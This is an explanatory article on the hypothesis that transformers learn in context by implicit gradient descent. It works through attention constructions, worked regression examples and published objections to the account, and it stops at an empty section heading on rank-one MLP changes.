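# Does in-context learning work by implicit gradient descent? The hypothesis and its tests

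## In-context learning and the levels at which it can be explained

In-context learning occurs when a language model improves at a task by using examples in its prompt, while its weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed. Suppose a prompt consists of the lines "bread → pain", "sea → mer" and "cheese →". A capable model continues with "fromage", though no line mentions French or translation. The two complete lines are demonstrations, or input-output examples of the task. The unfinished line contains the query, the new input whose output the model must predict.

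Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, named in-context learning and measured it in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with as many demonstrations as fit in its input, typically between 10 and 100. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises a pattern from its training. The French example could well be recognition, because the model's training text already included a great deal of French and the demonstrations may only indicate which of its skills to apply. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, similarly distinguish retrieving a task that occurred in training from learning one that did not.

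Any gain from demonstrations is puzzling, because neural networks ordinarily learn by changing their weights. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. GPT-3's weights were not updated between the test with no demonstrations and the test with many.

One influential proposal, the implicit gradient descent account, is that something similar happens inside the forward pass, the single run of computation from prompt to prediction. On this account, the temporary numbers that the network computes along the way, called activations, encode a small predictor called the implicit model. Successive layers fit this model to the demonstrations by gradient descent or a closely related method. Researchers still disagree in 2026 about whether language models work this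 way, partly because they have meant different things by the proposal.

### Next-token training and attention

A language model is pretrained on an enormous body of ordinary text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). During this training, gradient descent adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Training ends before anyone writes a prompt. Under the hypothesis, a second, implicit gradient descent would happen while the finished model processes the prompt.

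Nearly all work on the question concerns the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, and an attention part, which moves information between positions. Information from the demonstrations can therefore reach the query only through attention.

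The attention part multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query vector, a key and a value. (The query vector belongs to the machinery of attention and has nothing to do with the query in the prompt, except that every token, including those of the query, has one.) The dot product of one position's query vector with another position's key fixes how strongly the first draws on the second's value. With the query vectors, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

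Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a key. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the dot products from growing with that length. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, so that they become positive weights adding up to one, and the output at each position is a weighted average of values. The layer adds this output to the vector already there. A language model also masks later positions, so a token can draw only on itself and on what precedes it, and it runs several such "heads" side by side.

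Theorists often remove the softmax. In linear self-attention, the output for a query vector q is a plain sum:

Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = (Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q

The right-hand side is the same sum with the brackets moved, and it explains much of the interest in this variant. The layer in effect builds a matrix from the keys and values in the context and multiplies q by it, just as a linear model fitted to data multiplies a new input by its weight matrix. With the softmax, the brackets can't be moved, because each attention weight depends on all the keys. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, observes that the gradient descent constructions it reviews mostly assume linear attention, whereas the standard transformer uses the softmax.

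### Linear regression as a test case

Most researchers who compare in-context learning with known algorithms use linear regression, because the algorithms for it are simple. Each demonstration pairs an input xᵢ, a vector of d numbers, with an output yᵢ = w · xᵢ, sometimes with added noise. The experimenter draws a new weight vector w for every prompt and doesn't show it to the model, so the model cannot answer by recalling earlier prompts. The model receives N such pairs and a query input, and must predict the matching output.

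The usual measure of how badly a candidate w fits the demonstrations is the squared-error loss

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w by

w − (η/N) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

The correction is the sum, over all demonstrations, of an error times an input. The matrix in linear self-attention is similarly the sum, over all positions, of a value times a key. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) bases its version of the account on this similarity.

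Other estimators give the best fit outright. Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on the size of the weight vector. If the rows of X are the inputs and y lists the outputs, the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares. With fewer demonstrations than dimensions, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly and the inverse does not exist at λ = 0; ordinary least squares then takes the smallest of them. A positive λ pulls the weights towards zero, which helps when the outputs are noisy. If the hidden weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², then λ = σ²/τ² gives the lowest expected squared error of any predictor.

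A one-dimensional example shows how these relate. Take the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query 3. Ordinary least squares gives w = 10/5 = 2 and predicts 6. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives w = 10/6 and predicts 5. One gradient step from w = 0 with η = 0.1 gives w = 0.5 and predicts 1.5. Each further step removes a quarter of the remaining error, so after twenty steps w is within 0.01 of 2.

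Gradient descent gives the same predictor as least squares only if it is run to convergence. Ridge regression can also be computed in several ways. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) discusses three: gradient descent on the penalised loss, direct inversion of the matrix in the formula, and the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse as each demonstration arrives, without a full inversion. Gradient descent keeps a provisional weight vector and improves it, while the Sherman–Morrison method keeps a d-by-d matrix. Once finished, the methods make the same prediction on every query, so no one could tell from the predictions alone which had run.

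### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr, in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), used a supermarket cash register to distinguish the three levels of explanation involved here. The computational level covers what the register does and why. It adds, because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, and a refund cancels a purchase. The algorithmic level covers how the register adds, including how it represents numbers (such as in decimal digits) and what procedure it follows (starting from the right and carrying). The implementation level covers the physical parts. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register with quite different hardware.

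A customer who checks enough receipts can establish that the register adds, but cannot tell from correct totals whether it works in decimal or binary. Errors can help distinguish the two because, as Marr pointed out, different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. If the totals went wrong above 65,535, the largest number that sixteen binary digits can hold, that would be evidence that the register works in binary. Marr relied on such evidence in his own field. Experiments on human perception convinced him and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, although their theory of what the matching computes did not change.

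Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, set out what is now the standard way to apply levels of analysis to language models. The computational level covers the problem and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level covers the representations and processes that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers how the network's units and weights realise them. In one example, they reason from the training objective that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. GPT-4, asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. This explains the errors without describing how GPT-4 counts.

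On this reading, named learning algorithms belong to the algorithmic level. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) places Q-learning there because it is one of several ways a system can learn to maximise reward. That paper applies the levels to the process that trains a network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) applies them to the trained network itself, where the algorithmic question is which implicit algorithm the forward pass carries out. According to the implicit gradient descent account, that algorithm is gradient descent, which is also a training method, so it is easy to confuse the forward pass with the training process.

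### A dispute over a label

Akyürek and colleagues brought Marr's terms into the study of in-context learning, but their usage differs slightly from the standard one. They trained transformers on regression prompts and compared the predictions with those of textbook estimators. They placed this comparison at the "computational" level. They then looked for intermediate results such as Xᵀy using probes, small auxiliary networks trained to predict a chosen quantity from the activations. They called this work "algorithmic".

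The second label is uncontroversial. The first is awkward because they said the comparison aimed to identify the "kind of algorithms" that the transformer implements. Naming an algorithm is an algorithmic claim, but matching outputs support only a claim about the function computed. Their measure of agreement, the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, does not depend on how either set was produced. The computational label is therefore right if it is read as a statement about functions, but the word "algorithms" is too strong.

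"Ridge regression" can simply name the function from demonstrations to predictions, but "gradient descent" names a procedure, so it matters whether a claim about gradient descent concerns a model's predictions or how the model computes them. One gradient step from w = 0 gives w = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which is a scaled average of the inputs, each multiplied by its output. Maleki and colleagues call an estimator of this form the "averaging estimator". A circuit that computes this average computes exactly what one gradient step does, so its predictions can't favour one description over the other. Describing the computation as gradient descent is informative only over several steps, when later layers should work from the errors that earlier ones left.

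Ku and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two upper levels has begun to blur. Some cognitive scientists now ask which procedure would make the best use of limited computing power, and so extend the search for an ideal solution to the choice of algorithm. Transformers have similar limits. A network with few layers can perform only a few successive steps, which narrows the procedures that could produce its predictions but still leaves more than one.

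A condition at Marr's computational level can also be mislabelled as algorithmic. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) defines "algorithmic equivalence" between in-context learning and an optimisation algorithm to mean that the original model, given the demonstrations and a query, produces the same output as a model that the algorithm has updated on those demonstrations and that receives only the query. This condition is computational because it concerns only outputs. It works well enough for the paper's purpose, which is to test for differences, because two systems that give different outputs on the same problem cannot be running the same algorithm in the same way, even though identical outputs would not show that they are.

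### What the hypothesis asserts

Von Oswald and colleagues state the boldest version of the account. Their Hypothesis 1 concerns transformers trained to predict each element of a sequence from the ones before it (auto-regressive tasks). They propose that in-context learning in these transformers "is implemented by gradient-based optimization of an implicit auto-regressive inner loss", and that the data in the context determine this loss. Because of the words "is implemented by", this is a claim about the steps of the computation. For it to be true, the forward pass must set up something equivalent to an error measure on the demonstrations and then reduce it by following its gradient.

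The wording is not restricted to regression or small models, but they worked mainly with linear self-attention and expected the findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process". They thought gradient descent was perhaps one of many mechanisms behind in-context learning. Akyürek and colleagues proposed a version that is broader, because it allows any standard learning algorithm and not just gradient descent, but also narrower, because only "some instances" of in-context learning need fit it.

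Shen and colleagues objected that the literature had conflated two hypotheses of very different scope. Under their Hypothesis 1 (a label von Oswald and colleagues had also used), in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent on the whole model or some sub-model within it, for any weights that self-supervised pretraining produces and any well-defined task. Under their Hypothesis 2, the equivalence holds for at least some transformer weights on a given task. Proving Hypothesis 2 shows what the architecture can express, but not that training on text produces those weights.

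Shen and colleagues count regression-trained transformers under Hypothesis 2, along with transformers whose weights are set by hand, because of the training objective. A regression-trained transformer is trained on prompts from the same family of tasks on which it is later tested, and every sequence consists of input-output pairs followed by a query. Ordinary text has no such uniform structure, and in-context learning emerges in pretrained language models without anyone having trained them for it directly. Grouping regression-trained transformers with hand-built ones is a little harsh, since the former at least show that training can find a solution. Still, results on regression alone do not establish how pretrained language models learn in context.

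Their Hypothesis 1 is also easy to refute. Because it covers any pretrained weights and any task, a single counterexample is enough, but refuting it would not rule out that some language models use gradient descent for some tasks. The phrase "whole model or sub-model" also obscures the difference between fine-tuning and training an implicit model inside the activations. Fine-tuning is actual gradient descent on the model's weights, with the demonstrations as training data, and it is easy to run and to compare with in-context learning. A mismatch between the two does not by itself rule out an implicit model.

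### Three claims to keep apart

The evidence is easier to weigh when each result is matched to which of three claims it supports. The weakest claim is that a model computes the same function as a known estimator, meaning that both return the same prediction when given the same demonstrations and query. Comparing outputs can settle this if the prompts include some on which the candidate estimators give different predictions. Regression with fewer demonstrations than dimensions is useful here because many weight vectors fit the data, and each estimator selects among them differently.

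A stronger claim is that the model takes the same internal steps. Hand-built weights show that the steps are possible, and a probe can show that a trained model's activations contain the right intermediate quantity, but neither is enough to establish this claim. Ku and colleagues stress that finding a pattern inside a network does not show that the network uses it, and that researchers have to intervene, for example by replacing the activations at a chosen location and observing the effect on the output.

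The remaining claim is that pretrained language models compute the same function as an estimator, or take the same steps, and it needs evidence from such models. A language model might compute the same function without taking the same steps, or might match the estimator on lists of numbers but not on translation or sentiment tasks.

Recent work has not settled the matter. Maleki and colleagues, writing in May 2026, call the idea that each layer performs one step of gradient descent "still-debated", and *Beyond the Black Box* treats the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, examines when a pretrained transformer implements any learning algorithm in its forward pass. In *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026), in-context learning behaved much like classifiers trained by gradient descent on the same demonstrations,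 but also much like nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new case by its resemblance to stored ones and don't use gradients. Researchers are still extending the gradient-descent account to new settings. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, apply it to prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts and their scores. They relate attention over these to a reinforcement learning method, but the correspondence they prove is exact only under simplifying conditions.

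## Weight settings that make attention perform gradient descent

A gradient step and a linear self-attention layer both compute a sum over the demonstrations, and suitable weights make the two sums equal. Two groups, working in parallel, worked out such weights by hand. Von Oswald and colleagues leave out the softmax, and each layer performs one gradient step. Akyürek and colleagues keep the standard transformer, with its softmax and feed-forward parts, and need nine layers for the first step.

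### One layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues pack each demonstration into a single token eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), the numbers of the input followed by the output. The query is one more token, with its input in the x-part and a placeholder in the y-part. The implicit model is linear and starts from some weight vector w₀. Their Proposition 1 chooses four matrices. For a single output number, with a semicolon between the upper and lower blocks, they are

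W_K = W_Q = [ I, 0 ; 0, 0 ]

W_V = [ 0, 0 ; w₀ᵀ, −1 ]

P = (η/N) I

The matrix P, the projection, multiplies the result of the attention head before the layer adds it to the token.

The key and query matrices erase the y-part and keep the x-part, so the dot product of token i's key with token j's query vector is xᵢ · xⱼ. The value matrix turns token i into (0, w₀ · xᵢ − yᵢ), which is the starting model's error on that demonstration. The layer therefore leaves xⱼ alone and adds to yⱼ the quantity

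(η/N) Σᵢ (w₀ · xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · xⱼ).

One step of gradient descent from w₀ changes the weights by

Δw = −(η/N) Σᵢ (w₀ · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

so the added quantity is exactly −Δw · xⱼ, and the layer replaces yⱼ with yⱼ − Δw · xⱼ.

This amounts to learning because of a simple identity. The error of the updated model on demonstration j is

(w₀ + Δw) · xⱼ − yⱼ = w₀ · xⱼ − (yⱼ − Δw · xⱼ).

The attention layer produces the same errors as a step of ordinary gradient descent, but by changing the data instead of the model. It leaves the starting weights w₀ fixed in W_V and subtracts Δw · x from the y-part of each token. The query's y-part starts at −w₀ · x, so the subtraction turns it into −(w₀ + Δw) · x. Multiplying by −1 gives the updated model's prediction.

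A second layer with the same matrices receives the altered targets, so its values are the updated model's errors, and it performs a second gradient step. A stack of K such layers performs K steps of gradient descent.

For example, suppose the demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, w₀ = 0 and η = 0.2, so that η/N = 0.1. The tokens start as (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0). In the first layer, the values are −2 and −4 and the keys are 1 and 2, so the sum of their products is (−2)(1) + (−4)(2) = −10. The layer multiplies this sum by 0.1 and by each token's x, then adds the result to the token's y-part, which lowers the three y-parts by 1, 2 and 3.

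| | y-part of first demonstration | y-part of second demonstration | y-part of query | implied weight | prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| After layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| Least squares | | | | 2 | 6 |

Each layer halves the remaining error, because 1 − 0.1 × (1² + 2²) = 0.5. The fifth column shows the weights that explicit gradient descent would produce. The network does not store this weight vector, only each target minus its current prediction and, for the query, the negative of the current prediction.

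### Masks and the softmax

The equality depends on which tokens can attend to which. Von Oswald and colleagues compute keys and values only from the demonstrations, not from the query token. They call this a minor deviation from ordinary attention and say it is unnecessary when w₀ is close to zero, because the query token then contributes nothing. This is true in the first layer, but by the second layer of the example the query's y-part is −3, and including it in the sum would change the prediction from 4.5 to 1.8.

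A language model's causal mask creates a similar problem, because each demonstration receives corrections only from itself and earlier ones. In the example, the first layer still predicts 3, but the second predicts 4.74. Other weights can work with the mask. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) proves that a masked transformer can approximate ridge regression at every position at once, using only the demonstrations before each position. This transformer's attention layers need three heads to approximate a gradient step.

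The softmax is a larger departure. For a small score s, exp(s) is roughly 1 + s, so a softmax head approximately computes the linear sum plus an unwanted constant share of every value. Von Oswald and colleagues remove the constant with a second head. If both heads use the same values but one gives them the opposite sign, the constants cancel and the difference between the heads' scores remains. The result approximates a gradient step well when the scores are small and the two normalising sums are similar.

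### Supplying features and pairing inputs with outputs

A linear model cannot fit a curve, and few tasks in a language model's prompts resemble linear regression. Proposition 2 of von Oswald and colleagues brings in the feed-forward part of the transformer, also called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP. The MLP rewrites each token (x, y) as (m(x), y), where m(x) is a list of features, and the attention layer then takes a gradient step on

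(1/2N) Σᵢ (w · m(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

For instance, if m(x) = (x, x²), a model that is linear in the features is quadratic in x. The MLP's weights are fixed, so every prompt uses the same features, and only the linear model on top of them adapts to the demonstrations.

Starting from w₀ = 0, one such step gives the prediction (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ m(xᵢ) · m(x), a sum of the demonstrated outputs weighted by how similar their features are to the query's. Statisticians have known this kind of estimator as kernel smoothing since the 1960s, and it involves no optimisation. As with the averaging estimator, the gradient descent description differs from the kernel smoothing one only over several layers. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest a multi-layer version with an MLP only in the first block, so that every later step uses the same loss. In a language model every block has an MLP, and they leave open what happens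 when the features keep changing between steps.

Proposition 1 requires each token to contain both an input x and its output y, but in text the output comes later, in separate tokens. Proposition 3 shows how attention can combine them. Von Oswald and colleagues suppose that x and y occupy alternate tokens, each tagged with a code for its position. They choose a key matrix that extracts a token's position code and a query matrix that converts the code into that of the next token. Each x-token then attends to the y-token after it and copies y into the space that held its own position code. The x-tokens now have the required format, and another attention layer can set the leftover y-tokens to zero.

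This copying looks forward, which a causal mask forbids. In a language model the output token would have to fetch the input from before it, and attention can do that equally well. (Induction heads, a mechanism known from language models, include a similar copying step.)

### Gradient descent and ridge regression in a standard transformer

Akyürek and colleagues treat the vector at each position as a row of memory slots and build algorithms from four operations. "Mov" copies the contents of slots to the same position or a later one. Within a position, "mul" multiplies two stored matrices, "div" divides stored numbers by the absolute value of another stored number, and "aff" applies a fixed linear map and adds a constant. They prove that a single transformer layer can perform any one of these operations.

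The proofs exploit parts of the transformer that Proposition 1 leaves out. For "mov", position codes with very large entries make the softmax put practically all its weight on one chosen token. Multiplication comes from the curve of the GeLU, the nonlinear function inside the feed-forward part. For small a and b,

ab ≈ √(π/2) [GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b)].

With a = b = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.0099, against a true product of 0.01. Where the nonlinearity is unwanted, adding a very large number moves the input into a range where the GeLU is almost a straight line. Division uses layer normalisation, which rescales a vector by its spread. These operations are all approximate, but the error can be as small as the computer's arithmetic allows.

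Their Theorem 1 concerns a gradient step on one demonstration, with a ridge penalty λ:

w′ = w − 2α (x(w · x) − yx + λw)

where α is the learning rate. The chain moves x into the position of its y, computes w · x, subtracts y, multiplies the error by x, writes down w, adds the penalty, forms w′, moves w′ on to the next input and multiplies the two to get a prediction. That is nine operations. The number of layers does not depend on the dimension d of the inputs, and the number of slots grows in proportion to d, written O(d), since the chain stores only a few vectors of that length.

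These steps use one demonstration at a time, while those of von Oswald and colleagues use all of them at once. With 2α = 0.2, no penalty and a start at zero, the demonstration (1, 2) gives w = 0.4, then (2, 4) gives w = 1.68, and the prediction for 3 is 5.04. Each demonstration requires its own group of layers, so the prompts of 40 pairs on which Akyürek and colleagues trained their own transformers would require several hundred layers. The trained models had at most 16, so they could not have been running this chain of steps as written.

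Theorem 2 does the same for ridge regression, whose formula contains the inverse of XᵀX + λI. Since XᵀX is a sum of one term xxᵀ per demonstration, the inverse can start as I/λ and take in the demonstrations in turn. If A⁻¹ is the current inverse, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the next one as

A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹x xᵀA⁻¹) / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x).

Multiplying the inverse by the running total of xy gives the ridge weights. With λ = 1 in the running example, the inverse starts at 1, falls to 1/2 after the first demonstration and to 1/6 after the second. The weights after the two demonstrations are 1 and 10/6, which give predictions of 3 and 5, and the second prediction is the exact ridge answer.

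This exactness requires more memory because the inverse is a d-by-d matrix, so the number of slots grows as O(d²). Going by the slot numbers in their appendix, inputs with eight dimensions need about 35 slots for the gradient step and about 235 for the Sherman–Morrison update, not counting position codes. Inputs with a thousand dimensions need about 4,000 and 3 million slots for the two methods respectively.

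### Could a language model contain such weights?

Shen and colleagues found these weights hard to reconcile with real language models. They took the construction of von Oswald and colleagues and gave x and y 4,096 numbers each, the embedding size of the language model LLaMA. The key and query matrices would then each have 4,096 ones among some 67 million entries, and more than 99.99% would be zero. About 75% of the value matrix would be zero, even if the block for the starting model had no zeros. Fitting x and y together into 4,096 numbers would hardly change these figures. Shen and colleagues found a far smaller share of entries close to zero in LLaMA and another language model, GPT-J. They regard Akyürek and colleagues' construction as similarly sparse.

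Von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that their weights are not unique, because only the products W_KᵀW_Q and PW_V have to match. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) gives a short proof of the general fact for keys and query vectors. Take any invertible matrix M, multiply the query vectors by M and the keys by the transposed inverse of M, and every dot product stays the same:

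(M⁻ᵀk) · (Mq) = kᵀM⁻¹Mq = k · q.

This also holds with softmax, because the scores it receives are identical. If M has no zero entries, the new query matrix has zeros only in the columns that would read y, and the share of zeros drops from 99.99% to 50%. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) concludes more generally that a measurement on a single projection matrix describes the chosen representation, not the head. Shen and colleagues' counts are measurements of this kind.

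This reply is incomplete, because in the coordinates that von Oswald and colleagues use, the product W_KᵀW_Q is itself the matrix with 4,096 ones and zeros everywhere else, so the same objection could still be raised about the product. But the coordinates can be changed too, since x doesn't have to occupy the first half of a token and y the second. As the blog Made of Bugs puts it, the vectors that pass between a transformer's layers have no privileged basis, and we shouldn't expect their individual entries to mean anything. Rotating all the token vectors, and the weight matrices to match, spreads x and y over every entry. The product then has hardly any zeros, and the layer still takes the same gradient step.

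LLaMA has less of this freedom because it encodes position by rotating key and query vectors. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) reports that these rotary encodings restrict which matrices M leave attention unchanged. They do not restrict rotations of the token vectors, which happen before the model forms keys and queries, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that rescaling on the value side does not depend on how position is encoded. Zero counts therefore remain a poor test in LLaMA too. Rotary encodings also make the score depend on the distance between two tokens, which is a separate difficulty because Proposition 1 needs the plain product xᵢ · xⱼ.

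Rotating the coordinates doesn't change a matrix's rank or its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain directions. In any coordinates, the product W_KᵀW_Q of Proposition 1 must act, up to scale, as the identity on the directions that carry x and as zero on those that carry y. Looking for that pattern in the products would be a fairer test than counting zeros.

### The number of demonstrations

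Shen and colleagues' other main objection is that P = (η/N) I depends on N, the number of demonstrations, while a trained model's weights are the same for every prompt. With no demonstrations, η/N is infinite.

Regrouping the matrices doesn't remove the factor, which can move from P to the value matrix or to the keys but has to appear somewhere. The infinity is less serious than it looks, because it comes from defining the loss as an average. If a fixed constant c replaces η/N, the layer still takes a gradient step, now with learning rate cN, and with no demonstrations the sum is empty and the query token doesn't change. The problem is with long prompts. In the running example c is 0.1. If the prompt repeats each of the two demonstrations ten times, the first layer produces a weight of 10 and a prediction of 30, and every further layer makes the error four times larger. So with linear attention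 a weaker form of the objection still holds, because fixed weights give sensible steps only over a limited range of prompt lengths.

Although the softmax breaks the exact equality of Proposition 1, it removes most of the difficulty with the dependence on N, because its attention weights add up to one and the head therefore averages over the demonstrations, however many there are. For classification tasks, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) includes η/N in its general weights for a gradient step, but its softmax weights have an ordinary constant instead.

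Shen and colleagues also observed that between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps, GPT-J's in-context learning hardly changed, although its key, query and value matrices kept changing. They conclude that a proof for a single choice of weights is not enough. The freedom to insert M answers this only in part, since there is no reason to expect training to move the weights only among equivalent settings. But the construction also tolerates small changes. If P grows by a tenth, the layer's step is a tenth longer. Shen and colleagues measured the average change per weight, which cannot distinguish such harmless drift from a change of algorithm.

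### Scored examples and policy gradients

Kaneko and Baldwin adapted Proposition 1 for their prompts of scored answers. A token is now (yᵢ, rᵢ), where the vector yᵢ represents an answer and rᵢ is its score. The key and query matrices keep only the score, and the value matrix keeps only the answer. With the query token's score set to 1, the attention weight on answer i is simply rᵢ, and the layer adds

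(η/N) Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ

to the query's vector. Similarity between tokens, which controls the weights in Proposition 1, plays no part.

The comparison is with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes each sampled answer more probable in proportion to its reward. Its update contains the gradient of an answer's log-probability. In Kaneko and Baldwin's simplified output layer, this gradient is yᵢ − ȳ, where ȳ is the average answer under the model's current probabilities. Subtracting the mean from the scores makes them sum to zero, so the ȳ terms cancel and the REINFORCE update equals the sum above. With a different output layer, or without subtracting the mean, the two are only analogous.

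If two answers have scores of 3 and 1, centring changes the scores to +1 and −1, so the update moves towards the better answer and away from the worse one. With raw scores, it moves towards both. The softmax version can't move away from a bad answer either, because its weights are always positive. The prompts in the experiments displayed raw scores.

Kaneko and Baldwin also varied the number of scored examples, N, from 2 to 32 and found that the change in an answer's log-probability shrank roughly as 1/N. They read this as confirmation of the η/N in their weights. However, softmax attention spread over more examples would produce much the same curve even if the model did not follow a policy gradient. Kaneko and Baldwin describe the theorem as an existence result and do not suggest that pretrained language models use these exact matrices.

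### What an existence proof can show

A construction shows that a forward pass can perform gradient descent and puts an upper limit on the size of network required. Akyürek and colleagues' limits are on the size needed to implement each algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it.

The same kind of proof exists for rival algorithms. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) lists constructions for gradient descent, Sherman–Morrison updates and Newton's algorithm, which can invert a matrix in far fewer steps than gradient descent needs. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) mentions others for logistic regression and for gradient descent on nonlinear functions. Since the architecture can express all of these algorithms, the proofs give no reason to prefer one of them as the explanation of what a given model does.

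Size limits based on a construction can also be misleading, because a smaller transformer may be able to do the same computation. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small trained transformer with masked linear attention whose average squared error, 0.000058, was comparable to that of four gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.5. A known construction for the same prompts needs a larger transformer for just two steps. The trained model was either taking gradient steps in a way that requires a smaller transformer or doing something else, and the construction doesn't show which.

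Constructions are most useful for deciding what to look for in experiments, and the two families imply different things to look for. In Akyürek and colleagues' chain, the activations contain the weight vector explicitly, so a probe should be able to find it. In von Oswald and colleagues' layers, the targets shrink from layer to layer, as in the table above, and no position needs to store the weights. Failing to find a weight vector would therefore count against the first design but not against gradient descent in general.

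## Rewriting the context as a change of weights in any transformer

Another line of theory rearranges the formula for a transformer's output so that the context's contribution appears as a change to one of the weight matrices. This doesn't require hand-built weights, so it also works for pretrained language models. Several groups take it as evidence that in-context learning is a hidden form of fine-tuning.

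### The dual form of attention

Suppose gradient descent trains a linear layer that starts with the matrix W₀. Each training input xᵢ adds eᵢxᵢᵀ to the matrix, where the error signal eᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by minus the learning rate. A column times a row, like eᵢxᵢᵀ, is an outer product, and it has rank one. For a new input x, the trained layer gives

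(W₀ + Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ) x = W₀x + Σᵢ eᵢ (xᵢ · x).

The last sum is linear self-attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and x as the query. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this equation to find which training examples a trained network draws on for a given test input.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, read the equation in the opposite direction. They drop the softmax and separate the demonstration tokens x′ᵢ from the tokens xⱼ of the query itself. The output of an attention head for the query vector q is then

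Σⱼ W_V xⱼ (W_K xⱼ · q) + Σᵢ W_V x′ᵢ (W_K x′ᵢ · q) = (W_ZSL + ΔW_ICL) q

where

W_ZSL = Σⱼ (W_V xⱼ)(W_K xⱼ)ᵀ and ΔW_ICL = Σᵢ (W_V x′ᵢ)(W_K x′ᵢ)ᵀ.

W_ZSL is the "zero-shot" matrix, which the head would apply without demonstrations. The label is inexact after the first layer, because the query's tokens have already taken in information from the demonstrations. ΔW_ICL is a sum of outer products, like a gradient update. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values W_V x′ᵢ "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, which they then compare with actual fine-tuning.

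The algebra is correct, but the value W_V x′ᵢ is only analogous to the error signal in gradient descent. In training, an error signal depends on the layer's prediction and the target, and with squared error it is zero when the prediction is right. The value is a fixed linear function of a token. Nothing in the derivation compares a prediction with a target or makes the value zero for a demonstration that the model already handles well. Von Oswald and colleagues had to choose W_V specially to turn the values into errors.

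It is always possible to supply a loss afterwards. For any vectors vᵢ and kᵢ, the function L(W) = −Σᵢ vᵢ · (W kᵢ) has the gradient −Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ, so one step with a learning rate of 1 adds exactly Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ. Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, objected that Dai and colleagues had left the loss and the training data unspecified, and they supplied both in this way. They also restored the softmax, by replacing keys and query vectors with long lists of features φ for which φ(k) · φ(q) = exp(k · q). A softmax layer then gives the same output as the model Wφ(·) after one gradient step on

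L(W) = −(1/ηD) Σᵢ (W_V xᵢ) · (W φ(W_K xᵢ))

where η is the learning rate and D is the sum that normalises the softmax, which differs from query to query. This loss favours a W that maps each key to something pointing in the same direction as its value.

As Ren and Liu say, the structure of attention determines this loss, whereas in fine-tuning the task normally does. The loss has no minimum, since a larger W can always lower it. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so a second step would repeat the first without correcting any remaining errors.

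Ren and Liu used this loss to try to improve attention. Because W can grow without limit, they added a penalty on its size and worked out the matching change to the attention layer. In a layer trained on linear regression, the penalty worsened results, but reversing its sign made training faster. They attribute this to the effect on the rank of the attention matrix. Another change inspired by the same loss, passing the keys through a small MLP, sped up training slightly.

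### A rank-one change to the MLP

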